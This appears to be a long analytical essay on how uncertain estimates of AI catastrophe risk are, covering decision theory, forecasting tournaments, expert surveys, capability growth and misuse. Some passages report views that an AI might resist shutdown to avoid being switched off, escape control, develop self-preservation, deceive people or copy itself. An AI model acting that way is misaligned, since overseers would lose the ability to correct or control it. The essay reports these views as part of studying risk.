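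Most published estimates of AI risk are too large for this correction to matter much. As Ord and colleagues point out, it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters more for people who are nearly certain either way. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of one in a million, but allows a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is. The sceptic should then say about 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but allows a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, should come down to about 81%. Doubting one's own argument is a reason to make an extreme estimate less extreme, whether that means raising or lowering it.

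The method's weak point is that it needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what number to use. Researchers can make the number matter less by adding independent arguments, because a catastrophe would then require all of them to fail. The main study of black holes at the Geneva accelerator did this. It argued that such black holes would decay. If they did not, they should still carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

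### Why the mean and the median can disagree

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 30%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so she considers a chance between 0.01% and 0.1% as likely as one between 1% and 10%. Her median, the value that the true chance is equally likely to fall above or below, is about 0.55%. Her mean is about 3.7%, nearly seven times the median, because chances above 10% supply two-thirds of the mean even though she gives them only a 14% probability.

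Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safety measure costing 1 unit would halve its chance. If the true chance is p, the measure reduces the expected loss by 50p units, which exceeds its cost only if p is above 2%.

| True chance of catastrophe | Average loss avoided | Net gain from the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% (lowest) | 0.005 | −0.995 |
| 0.55% (median) | 0.27 | −0.73 |
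| 2% (break-even) | 1 | 0 |
| 3.7% (mean) | 1.87 | +0.87 |
| 30% (highest) | 15 | +14 |

The analyst should buy the measure if she wants the best average result, even though it is probably a waste of money, since there is only about a one in three chance that p is above 2%. She would lose at most 1 unit when p is low and gain as much as 14 when it is high. The saving is proportional to p, so her expected gain depends only on the mean of p. For a single decision of this kind, the width of the distribution is therefore irrelevant once the mean is known.

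The width matters again if she can learn more before deciding. If she could find out the true chance first, she would buy the measure only when it was above 2%, and her expected gain would rise from 0.87 to 1.41. The information is therefore worth up to about 0.54, more than half the price of the measure. If she were already certain that the chance was 3.7%, the same research would be worth nothing. This all assumes that the research would finish in time, which may not hold for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

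The result also depends far more on the top of the range than on the bottom. If she lowers the top from 30% to 10%, the mean falls to 1.4% and the measure is no longer worthwhile. If she instead lowers the bottom a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, the median drops by a factor of ten, but the mean falls only to 2.4% and the measure is still worthwhile.

### Does uncertainty make low risk more likely?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates argued that people who take uncertainty seriously should believe the risk is probably low. The essay adapts a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Bates dropped the deadline and took the invention of highly capable AI as given. Bates's version counts a catastrophe only if six things happen: developers have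 strong incentives to build and use such AI, safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones, nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause a disaster, the AI gets the chance to do great damage, it permanently disempowers humanity, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, for the probability of each of six steps given the ones before. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product, was 1.6%.

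The low results come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% would leave that figure unchanged. A world is dangerous only if every step has a high probability, so a single low one is enough to make it safe.

Critics replied that 1.6% is the wrong summary for making decisions. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be as low as 1.6%. Bates put the ordinary average of the simulated worlds at perhaps around 15%, close to the figure before the simulation. The two should be close, because when the answers for each step are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Uncertainty about the steps makes the distribution lopsided without lowering its mean. In the illustration above, the geometric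 mean is 0.55%, the same as the median, and an analyst who relied on it would turn down a measure worth buying.

There is a reasonable case for geometric averaging when several people forecast the same thing, because it stops one extreme answer from swamping the rest. Whether it suits this survey depends on what the 42 answers represent. Bates collected disagreement between people and treated it as uncertainty about the world. If one person gives a step a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, that doesn't show that the world must match one of their answers, because both could be wrong.

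Bates also acknowledged that the method fails if the answers for different steps are correlated, and that it relies on a single model in which every step is necessary for catastrophe. If there were several separate routes to catastrophe, one likely route would make a world dangerous, and the distribution could lean toward high risk instead. Within this model, most simulated worlds are fairly safe, which supports the essay's advice to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in. In the simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to gain power.

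### When the loss has no limit

The illustration fixed the loss at 100 units. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) studies the case where nobody can put a limit on the loss, and calls its result the "dismal theorem".

His argument starts from the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. In the formulas economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If analysts knew exactly how variable the outcomes were, they might use a bell curve, on which the probability of extreme events very quickly becomes negligible. But they have to estimate the variability from limited data, which gives a curve with "fat tails", on which that probability shrinks much more slowly. As disasters get larger, their probability falls more slowly than the harm grows, so the expected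 harm becomes infinite. No finite amount of data removes this problem.

To get usable numbers, Weitzman set a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, the amount a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, but he thought λ should be much higher for a whole civilisation. If λ is 1,000, his formulas imply that a society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end it. If λ is 100, the figure is about 33%. Nobody knows how to choose between these values, so an economist can reach almost any recommendation by choosing λ.

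Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen threats whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change. He considered climate change the most worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem requires extreme assumptions. In a simplified version, where α is how strongly people dislike risk and k is how quickly probability shrinks as consumption approaches zero, the expected harm is infinite only if α is at least k + 2. A society with a moderate dislike of risk would therefore still face a finite expected loss, even with fat tails. He also compared the theorem with past economic disasters, whose tails did not appear fat enough to trigger it.

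He argued that the assumption about near-zero consumption leads to absurd choices. A society that accepted this assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact was, even at odds of one in 10^1,000,000. The theorem also doesn't include policies, so it might show that the expected loss is infinite without showing that anyone can reduce it.

Weitzman had anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by capping the loss, but that the answer will then depend heavily on a cap nobody understands. The gap between 33% and 83% suggests that he was right, though Nordhaus was also right that the theorem alone is not enough to decide policy.

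For AI, the theorem applies to the range of outcomes, not to uncertainty about a probability. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so if the loss from a catastrophe is finite, uncertainty about its probability cannot make the expected loss infinite. Both racing ahead with AI and holding back can have extreme outcomes. Bates gives the example of a world that slows AI research for safety and then dies in a pandemic for which AI could have found a cure. If both choices carry an infinite expected loss, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

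### Choosing without an agreed probability

Lempert and colleagues proposed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of possible futures, then look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, according to the values of everyone involved. The computer searches for futures in which a favoured policy would fail, and the analysts revise the policy and try again. The best policies are often adaptive, with rules for changing course as new information arrives. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust.

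RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* contrasts this approach with predicting the future and then acting on the prediction, which can leave a policy vulnerable to surprises.

One common way to compare policies is by regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have. In the invented example, someone who buys the measure can regret it by at most 1 unit, if the true chance is tiny, while someone who refuses it can regret that by 14 units, if the true chance is 30%. A person who wants to minimize their worst possible regret should therefore buy it, whichever chances they think are most likely.

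Minimising regret still requires judgement about probability, because the person has to decide that 30% belongs in the range and that 90% does not. It also makes acting easier to justify. With the bottom of the range at 0.01%, the expected value rule recommends the measure only if the top is above about 15%, while the regret rule does so if the top is above about 4%. Someone who doubts the high estimates therefore has more reason to object to the regret rule.

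Robust decision making also requires a model that can generate possible futures. Economists have rough models of growth and pollution, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems, companies and governments would affect one another. For AI, the method's most useful advice is probably to prefer policies that people can tighten or relax as they learn more.

### Can a wide range justify anything?

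Critics worry that advocates can get any answer they like by widening the range. The worry is justified, because in the illustration, raising the top of the range from 10% to 30% made the measure worth buying without any new evidence. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises the similar move of giving an implausible claim a modest probability, such as 1%, and then relying on the enormous stakes to make it important. The post argues that such a claim needs extensive argument before it deserves even that probability.

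Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands money and threatens unimaginable harm, and however unlikely the threat, a large enough harm makes it seem rational to pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends acting on lower probabilities when the possible disaster is larger, argues that AI is different because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to rely on expert judgement. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to support them.

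The *Challenger* comparison is weaker than it looks, because those engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. The first reply also assumes that the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, which the critics deny. But the reply does show that the case for caution about AI need not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss.

Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, and that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. By the same test, people who put the top of the range at 30% should be able to describe how an AI catastrophe would happen and have reason to think the measure they propose would make it less likely. In the illustration, the measure halves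 the risk. If it were just as likely to raise the risk by half, its expected benefit would be zero, and it would not be worth adopting however wide the distribution was.

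## Do estimates for AI really differ more than those for other threats?

If AI risk is unusually uncertain, estimates for AI should differ more than estimates for nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. A fair test needs people to answer the same question about each threat, because estimates with different end dates or death tolls can differ even when the people who made them agree. The most direct test took place in 2022. Its AI figures are dated, since the forecasters stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT was released, but it allows a comparison between threats that surveys about AI alone do not.

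### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict world events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. Thirty of the experts specialised in AI, 13 in nuclear weapons and 14 in biological risks.

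Everyone first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Over four stages they exchanged forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and wrote up the main arguments for high and low numbers, with prizes for good arguments.

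Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts the other participants' forecasts and earns a better score for coming close. This rewards people for understanding those they disagree with, but nobody knows whether it also identifies the people who are right about the distant future.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The table compares the median superforecaster's estimate with the median specialist's for each threat. The institute published the AI figures with Hadshar, the pathogen figures with Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear war figures on its own.

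| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Gap in percentage points | Specialists' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | 0.15 (specialists lower) | 0.85 |
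| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.008 | 5.6 |

The gap between estimates, measured in percentage points, was largest for AI for both catastrophe and extinction. When the gap is measured as a ratio, AI also had the largest for catastrophe. For extinction, AI's ratio was only slightly larger than nuclear war's, and the ratio for engineered pathogens was far larger than either.

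I would not lean on that hundredfold gap, which rests on seven specialists.

The institute asked about pathogens causing a catastrophe or extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament. It kept these questions out of the team discussions because its funders feared that the debate might produce dangerous ideas. Between the two surveys, superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen about tenfold, while specialists raised theirs slightly.

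The two groups came closest on catastrophe from natural pathogens, which have a long historical record. Most teams put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity between 0.1% and 0.5%, then argued about how much modern medicine had lowered that chance. This fits the idea that people disagree less when they have a good historical record.

The gap in percentage points is the better guide to how much to spend, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Ratios show more clearly how differently people understand a threat, but they can become enormous when both probabilities are tiny. The two measures can even rank threats differently. AI specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and superforecasters put it at 0.01%, a 35-fold difference. The corresponding figures for nuclear weapons were 1% and 0.5%, which is only a twofold difference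 but a larger gap in points.

Disagreement also grew with the severity of the outcome. For engineered pathogens, specialists' estimates were 2.6 times those of superforecasters for an event that kills 1% of humanity, 3.8 times for one that kills 10%, and 100 times for extinction. For nuclear weapons, the ratio rose from 2 for catastrophe to 7.4 for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. For AI, the ratio was already 5.6 for catastrophe and rose only to 7.9 for extinction. Most of the disagreement about AI must therefore concern earlier steps, such as whether dangerous systems will exist and whether people will control them.

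### How far apart individuals were

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Across all the tournament's participants, leaving out answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction by 2100 covered these ranges:

| Cause of extinction | Low end | High end | High end as a multiple of low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | About 1 in a million | About 37% | About 390,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | About 7 in a million | About 4% | About 5,600 |
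| Natural hazards other than disease | About 1 in 7 million | About 1% | About 66,000 |

AI had the widest range on both measures, which is the tournament's best evidence for the uncertainty claim. But forecasts can differ by a large ratio even when a hazard is well understood. Scientists understand natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, far better than they understand nuclear war, yet the forecasts for natural hazards spread over a wider ratio. Few people have practice telling a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance, and this probably explains some of the spread for AI too.

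In a larger survey, experts and superforecasters differed almost as much on nuclear war as they had on AI in the tournament. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. That is a fivefold gap, compared with 5.6-fold for AI and twofold for nuclear weapons in the tournament.

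The experts also disagreed with one another. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters. These answers are only roughly comparable with the tournament's, because the question used a lower death toll and an earlier date. But 110 specialists are probably a better guide to disagreement among nuclear experts than the tournament's 13.

The most extreme public estimates for AI span almost the entire range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero.

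Such ranges depend heavily on whose estimates are included and what each person was estimating. Williams and colleagues list earlier nuclear surveys in which the experts' median estimates work out to between about 2.2% a year, for a nuclear attack of any size, and 0.11% a year, for nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity. These estimates differ twentyfold, but they concern different events, so the same person could hold both.

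The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the uncertainty claim. Forecasts of the risk from AI by 2100 differ more in percentage points than forecasts for the other threats in the tournament. Individual forecasts of extinction from AI also differ more, on either measure, than those for nuclear war or natural hazards. The comparison with nuclear war is less certain for catastrophes short of extinction, and too few specialists answered the questions on engineered pathogens to show how AI compares.

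### What 272 experts said about AI in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey, and it covers AI alone. This is the MIT survey whose experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team, from the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

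The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, though each expert rated the severity of only those they knew well. According to the wording MIT FutureTech published, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

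The 18 risks that reached 10% did so under business as usual. The five with the highest expected severity were these:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the panel's average | Chance with pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
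| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for instance, deceive people, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, so the two categories overlap. Environmental harm also stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, as did inequality and unemployment, and no risk fell below 5%.

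These figures are much higher than those from the tournament, where AI specialists gave only a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's, and a loss of $100 billion was enough even if nobody died. A total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust also counted, and experts were to use the most severe harm where several kinds were possible.

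The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap in the final scale, where a loss of $50 billion was too large to be "severe" but too small to be "catastrophic".

Combining the 18 risks would also be wrong. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and one event could count under several headings. They also didn't ask how likely the same harms would be without AI. Criminals and governments would carry out cyberattacks anyway, so the 21% doesn't measure how much danger AI adds.

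The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how widely opinions ranged. Saeri and colleagues describe that range only in words. Experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and they disagreed more about risks with no past cases to count, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), than about risks with some record, such as cybercrime. The lack of a record seems to matter when comparing one AI risk with another, as well as when comparing AI with other threats.

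### Why the experts disagree

Earlier surveys of AI researchers showed that opinions varied, but did less to explain why. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a survey of 738 experts in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance if AI came to outperform people at every task.

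Different expectations about the pace of progress explain part of the gap, but the two groups also disagreed about what advanced AI would do. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' median from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5.

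In the teams' written arguments, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that people in remote places would survive, and that governments would not give AI control of critical systems. People with higher estimates replied that handing over control would be too efficient to resist, and that an AI system might act against people to avoid being switched off. No experiment in 2022 could have settled most of these points.

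Field looked for broader patterns in the views of 111 people, most of them academic researchers, and found two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

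Clusters like these could produce very large differences in the final estimate. If one belief about what AI is shapes a person's answer at every step, moderate differences between people compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance gets a final estimate of 53%, about 130 times the 0.4% that someone else gets by giving each step a 40% chance.

Familiarity with the subject also varied. About 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better explanations might change their minds. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read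 about its dangers, so concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than their colleagues did.

The two camps overlap more than the clusters suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

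Vague questions make some disagreements look larger than they are. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic measures only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Forecasters might also classify the same deaths differently. If an AI system released a pathogen, one might count the deaths under AI and another under biological risk. But the tournament set precise death tolls and dates, and large differences remained, so vagueness cannot be the main explanation there.

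Self-selection could matter more, because everyone in these groups chose to take part. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Saeri and colleagues allowed experts to nominate themselves, and note that such people may be more worried than their peers. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a priority, so a gap between the groups may partly reflect the communities they came from. Selection can also bias the sceptical side, since superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

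### Whether debate or evidence has narrowed the gap

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence" after four months of debate, even though participants could win prizes for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems should forecast this way. These participants also overestimated how worried others were, which is harder to explain without some kind of bias.

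People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to see less risk. Among the fifth of participants who did this best, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists, a much smaller gap than in the full groups. But only five specialists were in that fifth, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, which may show only that they knew one another well.

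By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

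This favours the specialists on the speed of AI progress, but they were not better forecasters in general. They had also expected more progress than superforecasters in removing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, and were less accurate on both. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so knowing who forecast better does little to settle the dispute.

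Faster progress may not bring the two sides closer together either, because assuming AGI would arrive by 2070 widened the gap between their estimates in percentage points.

In surveys during the tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, when asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these threats.

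## What could capability growth lead to within ten years?

The danger over the next ten years depends partly on how fast AI systems improve. By late 2026 they were improving very quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check, and more slowly on work that needs judgement.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they take. Then it gives the same task to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. From results on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

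A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Their performance also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

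By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements were unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. In November METR published revised measurements based on much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

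At this rate the horizon grows tenfold each year. A horizon of 40 hours in late 2026 would become 400 hours in late 2027 and 4,000 hours, about two years of work, in late 2028. By 2036 it would be more than 200 million working years, a figure with almost no practical meaning. The trend may be a fair guide to the next year or two, but nobody can use it to forecast a decade.

Two outside analyses give more support to the trend than to the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking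 people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This mainly affects comparisons with older models, since difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length outside that range.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and little need for background knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers messier work, the research tasks that its own staff hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

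| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

OpenAI's agents still fail on most tasks that take a few hours, even though METR's tests indicate that the best models can complete week-long tasks. Naam (2026) uses this gap to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts are far too aggressive. For the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, he calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too high for Google's.

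A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI performance on real work improved as fast as it does on METR's tasks, it would reach the same level about 18 months later. OpenAI's figures do show rapid improvement, since its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. If it keeps growing, the delay could become much longer.

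AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found this rate across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the rate held more widely, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Far more people could then afford the same abilities, including some with bad intentions.

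### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. This process has started, but it is unclear whether it will speed up until people can no longer keep track of it.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal measurements and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety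 group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that is a lot to infer from one company's recent speed-up, especially when the estimated range for that speed-up is so wide.

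A doubling of speed also does not guarantee further doublings. Suppose capabilities double in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant pace and about 26 years if each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. A modest change in how research responds to better AI can therefore determine whether progress accelerates sharply or slows down.

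Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI does more research work, more research work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first link. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computer chips to run experiments, and extra AI researchers help little if they have to wait for the same chips. Davidson reasons that a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest version of this limit, but chips could still become the bottleneck later.

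Faster research matters for safety because many safeguards take a fixed amount of time to build. Suppose a company or government needs a year to develop and test protections for a new level of capability. At the present doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that year. If the doubling time halved, they would grow about a hundredfold, and the protections would be designed for systems no longer in use at the frontier.

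AI could also speed up safety work, but perhaps not as much as capability research. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training is most effective where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much capability research fits that description, but deciding what a dangerous system might do, and how to test for it, needs more judgement. Laws and negotiations between governments will also take human time, however good the models become. In September, Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

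### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

A biological catastrophe would require someone who wants mass death, a model that gives them real help, the right materials, a successful production process, and a release that outpaces the public health response. AI can help most with knowledge, such as explaining published research or working out why an experiment failed.

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, though it is much weaker evidence of danger than a demonstration that the model gives such help.

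The physical work is the weakest step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. An AI adviser might have solved some of its problems, but it could not have supplied manual skill or good equipment. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are very weak evidence of how much AI advice would help in a laboratory.

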